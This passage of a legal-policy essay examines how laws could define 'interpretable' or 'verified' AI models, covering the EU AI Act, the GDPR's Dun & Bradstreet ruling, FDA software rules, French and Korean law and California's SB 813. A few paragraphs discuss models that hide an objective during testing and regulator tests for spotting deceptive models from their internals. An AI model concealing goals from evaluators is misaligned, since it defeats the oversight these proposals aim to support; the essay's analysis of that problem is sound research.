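# Drafting a legally enforceable definition of an interpretable or verified AI model

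## What must a legal definition of "interpretable" or "verified" do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now help to decide who gets a loan, read medical scans and write software, but often nobody, including their developers, can explain in detail how they produce their outputs. Some researchers and legislators therefore want the law to treat a model differently if people can understand it or if someone has checked it. The proposals take several legal forms. A licensing rule would require an authority to approve a model before a company could offer it, and a ban would keep unqualified models off the market. A procurement rule would bind only public buyers. A liability shield would protect the developer of a qualifying model from some lawsuits. In each case, an official, auditor or judge has to decide whether a particular model is "interpretable" or "verified", and money or market access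 depends on that decision.

Legislators are already drafting conditions of this kind, though so far in other terms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would pair a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose information about a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds the federal government's own systems, is closer to the subject here because it calls for a "meaningful explanation" of decisions. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* examines that directive and starts from the premise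 that a "requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection."

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) compares legal definitions of AI and finds that a few words can change whom a law reaches and how agencies enforce it. It adds that US legislators have had less room for error since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but if it leaves a term vague without doing so, the agency must expect judges to interpret the term independently.

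### What the words mean

A model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. Most current models are neural networks, which *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes as millions or billions of simple units arranged in layers, each layer passing signals to the next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern how strongly one unit affects another. Anyone who has the model's file can read every weight but will learn almost nothing from it, because no single weight stands for a rule that a programmer chose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

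A model is interpretable if a stated audience can understand its workings or outputs well enough for a stated purpose. For example, a bank might score loan applications with a short decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions about income and debts. The tree is interpretable to a loan officer who must justify a refusal, because the officer can follow the branches by hand. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* notes that developers know how to build interpretable models for tables of data, while the same work for images and audio is at an early stage.

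A bank with a neural network would probably fall back on an explanation method, a technique for explaining a model's output after developers have built the model. For a rejected applicant, some methods find the most similar imaginary applicant whom the model would have accepted and report the differences. Others rank the inputs that mattered most. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. A ranking can look sensible without being faithful, so a statute that accepts any explanation does not require an interpretable model.

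Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of the property it must have, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. Suppose the specification is that the lending model must not take an applicant's race as an input. An engineer can verify that in minutes by reading the list of inputs. But this may achieve little, because a model can learn to discriminate from other variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes, as Coglianese and Crum point out. The model would then pass verification, but its specification would fail validation. The strictest kind of verification is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

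An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. So "verified" on a certificate could mean a proof, a passed test or an auditor's favorable opinion of the firm's security practices. If the statute does not specify which of these it requires, the developer will choose the cheapest.

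### The seven parts of an enforceable definition

An enforceable definition needs seven parts. A legislator might write "High-risk models shall be interpretable," which addresses only the first two, both vaguely.

1. The object covered. "High-risk" could refer to the use, such as lending or hiring, or to the model's raw capability. "Model" may or may not include the filters, search tools and standing instructions that a company wraps around it. AI products also change often, through new data or reconfiguration, so the drafter has to say whether an updated model needs a fresh certificate.

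2. The property. A global explanation describes a model as a whole and a local one accounts for a single decision. A lender might manage a local explanation for every refusal and have no global explanation to offer.

3. The audience or purpose. An engineer hunting for a fault needs something different from an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. The drafter need not cater to each individual: *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) observes that legal explanations may address categories such as the "average" patient or customer.

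4. The test. This is the procedure that produces the evidence. In a simulatability test, for example, people who have studied a model try to predict what it will do in new situations. Enacted law can lack this part too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, and Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that it sets neither a fidelity threshold nor a method of verification.

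5. The threshold. Somebody has to say whether correct predictions in 70 cases out of 100 are enough, or whether it takes 99. The mark can also be a comparison, as in the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's proposal to keep black-box models out of high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs as well.

6. Who decides. The candidates include the developer, an accredited auditor, an agency and a court. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a provider may satisfy the letter of a statute by attesting to its own compliance while outsiders remain unable to check the underlying claim.

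7. The legal consequence. Refusal of a licence, a fine and the loss of a liability shield call for different degrees of certainty. This part should also settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a licence that is normally the developer, and under a fine it is normally the regulator.

US nuclear regulation supplies most of the parts that such a definition needs. A reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) presents this rule as a model for AI. The object is a reactor design, the property is freedom from core damage, the threshold is once in 10,000 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides. Engineers can carry out the test because they have failure rates for pumps and valves and know how to combine them. Nobody has comparable data for the components of a large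 neural network, so the test and the threshold will probably be harder to draft than the other five parts.

### How much to fix in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards, which in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that engineering bodies publish. A speed limit is a rule because its content is set before anyone drives. A duty to drive carefully is a standard because a judge decides what it requires afterwards, when applying it to what a driver did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret when they plan their conduct and for courts to apply later. People are also more likely to behave as the lawmaker intended when they can find out cheaply what a rule requires of them.

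AI law has examples of both rules and standards. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In the US, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats both figures as proxies for capability. These thresholds are rules, and a developer can tell from its own records whether a model exceeds them. The principle "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which Schuett and colleagues give as an example, is a standard.

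"High-risk models shall be interpretable" is a standard. A legislature could enact it with little effort, but developers would then have to guess its meaning and judges would have to settle it. Kaplow argues that a detailed rule is worth the effort of drafting when many people face the same question, as thousands of lenders might. For the handful of companies that train frontier models, deciding case by case could take less work. Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position by another route. They would begin mostly with principles under close supervision, build up the regulator's expertise, and move towards rules over time. They assume that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules, and they accept that anyone who disputes their assumptions might prefer more rules. Their assumption about regulators is shaky for interpretability, since judging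 whether a company understands its model takes much the same expertise as writing the test.

Drafters also have to choose what the law regulates. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Design-based regulation, which they call technology-based, specifies how the firm acts, as Article 10 of the AI Act does for the statistical properties of training data. Performance-based regulation specifies the result, as when an AI-assisted braking system has to pass the same test as any other car's brakes. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan. Food processors under such rules must identify the points in production where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and set their own limits there. California's SB 53, as the legal blog Alston Privacy summarises it, similarly requires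 large AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Any of these types of rule can serve the same goal. A design rule might allow only decision trees below a certain size, while a performance rule might require that loan officers predict the model's decisions with a stated accuracy. A management rule would require the developer to write down how it will study its models and then follow that plan. Coglianese and Lazer conclude from case studies of food safety, chemical accidents and pollution that the management approach can work where firms differ widely and their outputs are hard to monitor. AI fits that description. They also acknowledge that the approach leaves unclear what counts as good management. Another drawback is that a management rule can operate without defining "interpretable", but it then gives officials no ground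 for refusing a model that isn't interpretable.

### Why neutrality and testability conflict

Legislators usually want AI law to be technology-neutral, meaning that it states the required result without prescribing or favouring a technique. One reason is that such law needs less revision as technology changes. Adams and colleagues report that drafters had to revise definitions of AI that listed capabilities after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, whereas the broad term "automated decision system" in the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 needed no update. That bill never became law, however, so its wording was never tested in a dispute. Another reason is to leave room for innovation. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that design standards, which prescribe how to comply, often discourage or even outlaw new methods.

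The more exactly a clause describes its test, however, the more closely it is tied to the kind of model the test was designed for. An auditor can count the branches of a decision tree but not those of a neural network, which has none. The method that looks for the nearest successful applicant depends on a notion of distance, which makes sense for income and age but much less for the pixels of an image. If the clause instead specifies only an outcome, firms may meet the requirement on paper and evade its spirit, as The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* warns. Simulatability is one of the few tests that come close to being both precise and general, since people can try to predict any model's output, whatever is inside it.

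### Who has proposed such requirements, and who resists

Wasil and colleagues made one of the most explicit proposals in 2024. Under their approach, called affirmative safety, the developer bears the burden of showing a regulator that its activities keep named risks below thresholds the regulator has set. Their illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internals or its training. For internals, regulators could require simulatability tests, or a harder exercise in which developers receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive. All the models behave identically on the chosen inputs, so the developers must identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone. Regulators could also demand formal verification that a powerful system will behave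 safely within provable capability bounds.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no finding about models' internal computations that had meaningfully strengthened a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for frontier systems. The most common formal work addressed the narrower question of whether a small change to an input can alter the output. The paper also gives no method for converting success at spotting deceptive models into a probability such as 1 in 100,000, so a regulator could have both a test and a threshold but no way to connect them.

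In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. They would allow even an inscrutable system to operate if it supplied a safety proof for each action it recommended, so the definition would apply to the action rather than the model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already collected several doubts about such proofs, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that "provably safe" general intelligence may not be feasible at all. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a law requiring laboratories to publish small models distilled from their large ones for outsiders to study. The FRONTIER Act, which reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency,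 Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the heaviest state approaches to frontier models have failed and more moderate ones have passed.

The main objection to a mandate is that it would demand evidence that nobody can yet reliably produce. Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same test record as a model that never had one, so good results cannot establish that the objective is absent. Examining the model's internals might, but they judge those methods too immature to do so alone and prefer voluntary pilots to near-term mandates. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a paper broadly hopeful about the field, also describes the problem of making credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms as "largely unsolved", even for models whose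 weights are public. Existing legal duties raise a similar problem. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) find few concrete ways to turn the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor could perform.

Coglianese and Crum argue that a regulator who fixes one design or one performance test for all AI will get it wrong, because AI is many technologies with many uses, all of them changing. Better science would not remove this objection. But they exempt narrow applications such as the braking system, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary testing is often enough for bias or for robustness to specified disturbances. Their objections are much stronger against a single definition that has to cover frontier models than against one written for a lending model.

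## How do existing laws say that people must be able to understand an AI system?

Some laws in the European Union, the United States, France and South Korea already require that somebody be able to understand an AI system or a decision made with it. None defines "interpretable", but each specifies who must understand what, usually for a stated purpose. The laws differ most in how anyone would check that understanding and in what happens when a system is too complex to explain.

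### The EU AI Act: deployers, overseers and people affected

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

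*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose the bank's model returns 0.31 for an applicant. On a weak reading, the bank can interpret that output if it knows that 0.31 is an estimated probability of default and how often such estimates are wrong. A good manual would provide this information for any neural network. On a strong reading, the bank must also be able to tell why this applicant scored 0.31, which a manual cannot explain.

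The Act supports both readings. Recital 72, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the strong one because it describes systems designed so that deployers can understand how they work. Recitals help judges interpret an EU law but impose no duties themselves. The list of what the instructions for use must contain supports the weak reading. It includes the system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such capabilities can argue that it has nothing to report. The same list requires the provider to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, but does not require a measure of transparency.

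The meaning of "sufficiently" also depends on which deployer the provider has in mind. A large bank's statisticians could understand documentation that a small lender's staff could not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the Act's article on AI literacy so that companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Providers therefore have to make a system clear enough for deployers' staff, even though the law sets no minimum for what those staff know about AI.

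Article 14 concerns the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. They must be able to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists interpreting outputs correctly among the article's key requirements. "Correctly" is more demanding than "sufficiently" because it implies that an interpretation can be wrong. An assessor could test this by giving overseers a set of cases, some with faulty outputs, and counting how many faults they catch.

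The rest of the sentence weakens the demand. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires the system to enable overseers to interpret its output "as appropriate and proportionate", taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. If no good tool exists for a certain kind of model, a provider can argue that less is required of it. The article also sets no threshold for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the model, so an overseer might correctly interpret a plausible but unfaithful explanation and still misunderstand the model. The wording does not settle whether the overseer must correctly interpret the explanation or the model itself.

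*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

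Neither of these is the inner working of the model. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application because of a low score, a short employment history and an existing debt. The bank could describe those three elements, and the weight the officer gave the score, without knowing how the model produced it. That would be harder if the score were the only reason for the refusal. But such a decision will often fall under the EU's data protection law, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, therefore argues that the article may have limited practical effect. Its main use is probably for decisions in which a person takes a real part, since the data protection right covers only fully automated decisions.

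### When the duties begin

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product covered by Annex I. For machinery, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, also to apply by 2 August 2028.

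The European Parliament and Council gave the late arrival of technical standards and guidance as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The legislature had required systems to be "sufficiently transparent" before anyone had written down what would satisfy that requirement, and then judged that enforcing the high-risk rules without those standards and guidance would cost too much. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among the Commission's plans for 2026. The draft guidelines that the Commission released in May, described in Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, address the earlier question of which systems are high-risk.

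Many systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt, because the rules cover them only if their design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, one unit is enough for a design to count as already on the market, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards with no new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an opaque model unchanged, even where an update would make it easier to understand.

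It is unclear when the right to explanation in Article 86 takes practical effect. The Omnibus did not amend the article, which still applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in Holistic AI's amended text of *Article 113* and on artificialintelligenceact.eu's page for *Article 86*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III start on 2 December 2027. A bank that receives a request today could answer that no system is yet high-risk in law. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which nobody postponed. The bank probably has the better argument, because the list takes effect through the classification rules, and those rules also exempt some of the listed systems. The exemption for systems already on the market covers "operators", which includes deployers, so as worded,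 the right may never apply to decisions made with an older system that stays the same.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires of an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. Article 15(1)(h) requires whoever controls the processing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court has interpreted those words in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

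An Austrian operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the company had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. She sued again, and a Vienna court had to decide exactly what information the company should give her.

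It appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that the company had processed for each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value assigned to CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert added that the company should supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. Anyone with the list could have used a calculator to test compliance. The Vienna court asked the EU court whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

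In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union instead began with the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. From this it derived a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula alone does not satisfy that right, nor does a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person could not use either. The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data went into the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which does not bind the Court, adds that they must also understand how the data were used. The complexity of a system does not excuse its controller from the duty to explain.

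The court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court might accept as sufficient a statement of to what extent a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. For example, CK might learn that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address two years longer. An explanation method can produce such a statement for almost any model, so on this reading the GDPR does not require an interpretable one.

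The phrase "actually applied" does require the explanation to be faithful. The court held that if Dun & Bradstreet used one procedure for the operator and described another to CK, the company must explain the difference. But the judgment contains little about how to establish that an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify that the decision rested on it. The Court of Justice replied that her right to check her own personal data comes from a different part of Article 15, and it did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. A statement that two more years at an address would have changed the model's answer can be true and still omit the factor that mattered most, and CK would have no way to know.

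Trade secrets were the company's main defence. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. That authority or court needs the details that the Court of Justice considered useless to CK, because it has to judge whether the formula deserves protection and whether the explanation matches it.

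The judgment makes it easier to predict what courts will accept, but it came more than five years after the first Austrian ruling, and the Vienna court then had to apply it to CK's case. Drafters can also learn from how the Court of Justice interpreted the word "meaningful". It compared the language versions of the GDPR and found that the Dutch one emphasises usefulness, the Romanian one relevance and the Spanish one importance. It treated these senses as complementary, so information has to satisfy all of them.

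It is uncertain how far the ruling applies to the AI Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that it does apply, because Article 86 also uses the word "meaningful" and also exists to let people exercise other rights. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC infers that an explanation must be good enough for a consumer to spot a breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and to complain to a regulator. It wants guidelines to say so, and to require deployers who refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short time limit. The argument is persuasive about how clear an explanation must be but weaker about what it must contain, because the GDPR refers to the "logic involved" in a decision, while Article 86 refers to the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. A bank could fully describe that role and those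 elements without disclosing anything about its training data.

### A US exemption for software that doctors can review

An exemption in American medical device law is the closest existing parallel to a legal privilege for understandable AI. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before sale. In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The aim is to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

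The FDA's September 2022 guidance sets out four criteria that software must meet to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring instruments. It must work with medical information that professionals ordinarily discuss with each other. It must support a professional's decision and not dictate one. The fourth criterion is the independent review, for which the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include plain-language descriptions of the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show relevant facts and known gaps for each patient, such as a missing test result.

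A hypothetical product that suggests blood-pressure drugs to family doctors would very likely meet all four criteria, and the company could sell it without FDA review. The product reads the patient's age, kidney test result, current prescriptions and latest blood-pressure reading from the clinic. It returns several suitable drugs with the treatment guideline passages that support each. It analyses no image or signal, uses ordinary medical information and leaves the choice to the doctor, who can see that a poor kidney result ruled out one drug and can look up the guideline.

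Small changes could alter the result. If the company added a wearable sensor that sampled blood pressure continuously, the software would be analysing a pattern and would fail the first criterion, however clear its reasoning. If a patient's other conditions ruled out every drug but one, the software would return a single recommendation, which the 2022 guidance treated as a specific directive outside the exemption. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software can still legally be a device, so the company would be relying on the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules.

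The law is hardest to apply when a company replaces the guideline with a neural network trained on a million patient records. The company can describe the network's general method, its data and its success in trials, and the guidance mentions machine learning among the methods that a developer might summarise. But the doctor still can't retrace why the network ranked one drug above another for a particular patient. The product could qualify if the "basis" for a recommendation means the general method and the evidence for it, but probably not if it means the reasons that apply to that patient. Article 13 of the AI Act has the same ambiguity. The FDA's guidance does not bind the courts, which after *Loper Bright* would interpret the statute for themselves.

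According to the 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The same algorithm and manual could therefore qualify in a family doctor's office but fail in an emergency room. Because the statute covers what the software is intended to enable, the company does not have to show that doctors in practice check the recommendations before following them.

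### France and South Korea

French law has gone furthest in excluding a type of system. In June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, upheld a data protection provision that allowed public authorities to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. It relied on several safeguards, including that the authority must keep control of the algorithm and its changes so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

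The rule on self-revision would allow most neural networks, because they stop changing once training ends, and an authority that tests and approves each new version has validated the change. But the authority would still have to explain its decisions in detail. A simple points system that adjusted its own weights every night would violate the rule even if a clerk could read every weight, because the Council's concern was whether officials control the rules they apply.

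The duty to explain is also more specific in France than under the GDPR. On request, an authority must tell the person how and to what extent the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, and what operations it performed. It must also give the parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting as applied to that person's situation. A court could check each item. The two also treat secrecy differently. The EU court asks a judge to balance a trade secret against the person's right, whereas the Council held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm whose principles it cannot communicate without revealing a protected secret.

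South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. As far as is technically possible, operators that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan screening and hiring, must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data. The Act also states a general principle that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

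The statute doesn't specify whether feasibility depends on the operator's own model or on any model that could do the job. Suppose a lender uses a neural network that nobody can explain well. If only that network counts, the lender has to explain very little, and it has reduced its duty by choosing an opaque design. If the comparison includes a decision tree that would perform as well, the lender could have explained its decisions and failed to. The first interpretation fits the wording better. Enforcement is also mild at present. The ministry in charge can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine for defying an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has said it will hold back on fines for at least the first year.

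### A property of the model or a relation to a reader?

The table sets out whom each provision protects or equips, and which words make the duty lighter or heavier.

| Provision | Who must understand | What they must be able to do or learn | Words or rules that adjust the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13(1) | The deployer | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | "Sufficiently" |
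| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | The human overseer | Interpret the output correctly | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Gives way to other EU law |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | Understand the decision well enough to contest it | Complexity is no excuse |
| US section 520(o)(1)(E) | The health professional | Review the basis for a recommendation | Urgent uses do not qualify |
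| French decision 2018-765 DC | The person affected | Learn in detail how the system treated their case | No unexplained system as sole basis |
| Korean AI Basic Act | The person affected | Learn the result, the main criteria and an outline of the data | "Technically possible" |

Almost all of these provisions concern whether a particular reader can understand or use information about a system. Even under Article 13, which is worded as a design requirement, compliance depends on what a deployer can do with the system. So nobody can certify that a model complies by inspecting only the model. A formula that would satisfy the Viennese expert is inadequate for CK, and a doctor can review a drug recommendation on a quiet afternoon but not in an emergency. The clearest exception is the French rule on self-revising algorithms, which refers to a feature of the system, though that feature is not interpretability.

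The provisions place the burden on different parties when a model is hard to explain. South Korean law requires an explanation only to the extent possible, so the burden falls on the affected person. Under the GDPR the company still owes an explanation, although a fairly simple one may be enough. In France the public authority cannot use the system as the sole basis for its decision. Only the French approach gives a developer a strong reason to build a model that people can understand, and it applies only to fully automated decisions by public bodies.

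A relational definition is easiest to apply after a decision, when a court is considering a particular person and a particular explanation. An authority that must approve a model before sale does not yet know who will read its outputs. Under the American exemption, the developer states the intended user and use in advance, and the software is judged against that statement. A licensing rule could do the same, but approval would then cover only the users and uses the developer had named, and a general-purpose model has too many of both to list.

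## What do laws on AI verification actually check?

Legislators in California and the US Congress have recently written about verification rather than understanding. Their texts provide for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI models or their developers. Under these texts, outside reviewers mostly examine a company's internal controls and its plan for managing risk. Only a few clauses depend on the model's own properties.

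### California's SB 813

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

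The statute defines a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" around an AI model, to the extent that a company needs them to comply with state law. An AI auditor is anyone who conducts such an audit for someone else. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated because the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of a system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

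Suppose a company sells a credit-scoring model in California and has to comply with the state's discrimination laws. An auditor would check whether the company tests each new version for disparities between groups, who reviews the results, and whether anyone can release a version that failed. The company could pass even if the auditor never ran the model or learned why it gave an applicant a particular score. If the company's tests looked for the wrong disparity, the model could keep discriminating even though the controls worked as designed.

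The definition of an IVO relates more closely to the model, because it concerns the risks that a model poses. But it describes what the organisation must be good at without obliging it to do anything. The statute contains no procedure for assessing a model, no pass mark and no certificate. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but the report need not include a finding about any model. An IVO is also defined as an auditor that conducts compliance audits, yet under another clause it can register without conducting them.

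The scheme is voluntary, so no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before it develops, deploys or operates an AI system in California. The main incentive is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may consider the fact that an auditor carried out an audit under a standard "identified under this chapter". The audit does not decide the case.

Courts will have to work out what that rule covers. It refers to the performance of an audit and not to its result, so presumably a defendant could introduce a favourable audit and a plaintiff an unfavourable one. The auditor does not have to be an IVO. Which standards the chapter "identifies" is also unclear. The agency must identify existing standards when it drafts its criteria for IVOs, but those criteria are for judging auditors, not models. The rule may change little, since American courts generally let a defendant show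 that it followed recognised safety practices and let the jury decide how much that proves.

### What California left out

Earlier versions of the bill covered the model more directly. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official digests of the bill's versions, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the text of 16 June 2026.

| Version of SB 813 | What the outside body examines | Effect in a lawsuit |
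|---|---|---|
| Early version | AI models and applications, which it can certify and decertify | A court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise |
| 16 June 2026 | Whether a system or model complies with state law or meets an "advanced safety standard" | No liability solely for failing to meet a standard |
| As signed | Internal controls needed for compliance with state law | No liability solely for failing to meet a standard; an audit is relevant but not conclusive |

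In the early version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have had to present a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified, including risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that act autonomously. The presumption of reasonable care would have applied only if the organisation had certified the model at the time of the plaintiff's injury. A developer that updated its model every few weeks would therefore have needed to know whether the certificate covered the new version.

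The June version instead required a state commission to write a minimum standard for judging whether a model complied with state law, and an advanced standard for judging whether it substantially exceeded that minimum. The advanced standard had to include criteria for whether the model had achieved and maintained an appropriate level of risk, given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected. That is fairly close to a definition of a verified model, although the commission would still have had to decide what "appropriate" meant. The signed law has neither the commission nor the standards.

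The June version also would have taken effect only if the legislature enacted AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, and would have provided for suspending the registration of any AI auditor. The signed law does not depend on AB 1405 and regulates only auditors that want to become IVOs. SB 813 alone therefore does not stop an unregistered firm from selling AI audits, and a developer could try to rely on such an audit in court.

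The legal reward for developers shrank along with the part of the bill that examined models. These changes are consistent, because a legislature can let a jury consider an audit without deciding what a certified model is, but it needs some idea of that before it can presume that the developer of a certified model took care.

### One developer under the FRONTIER Act

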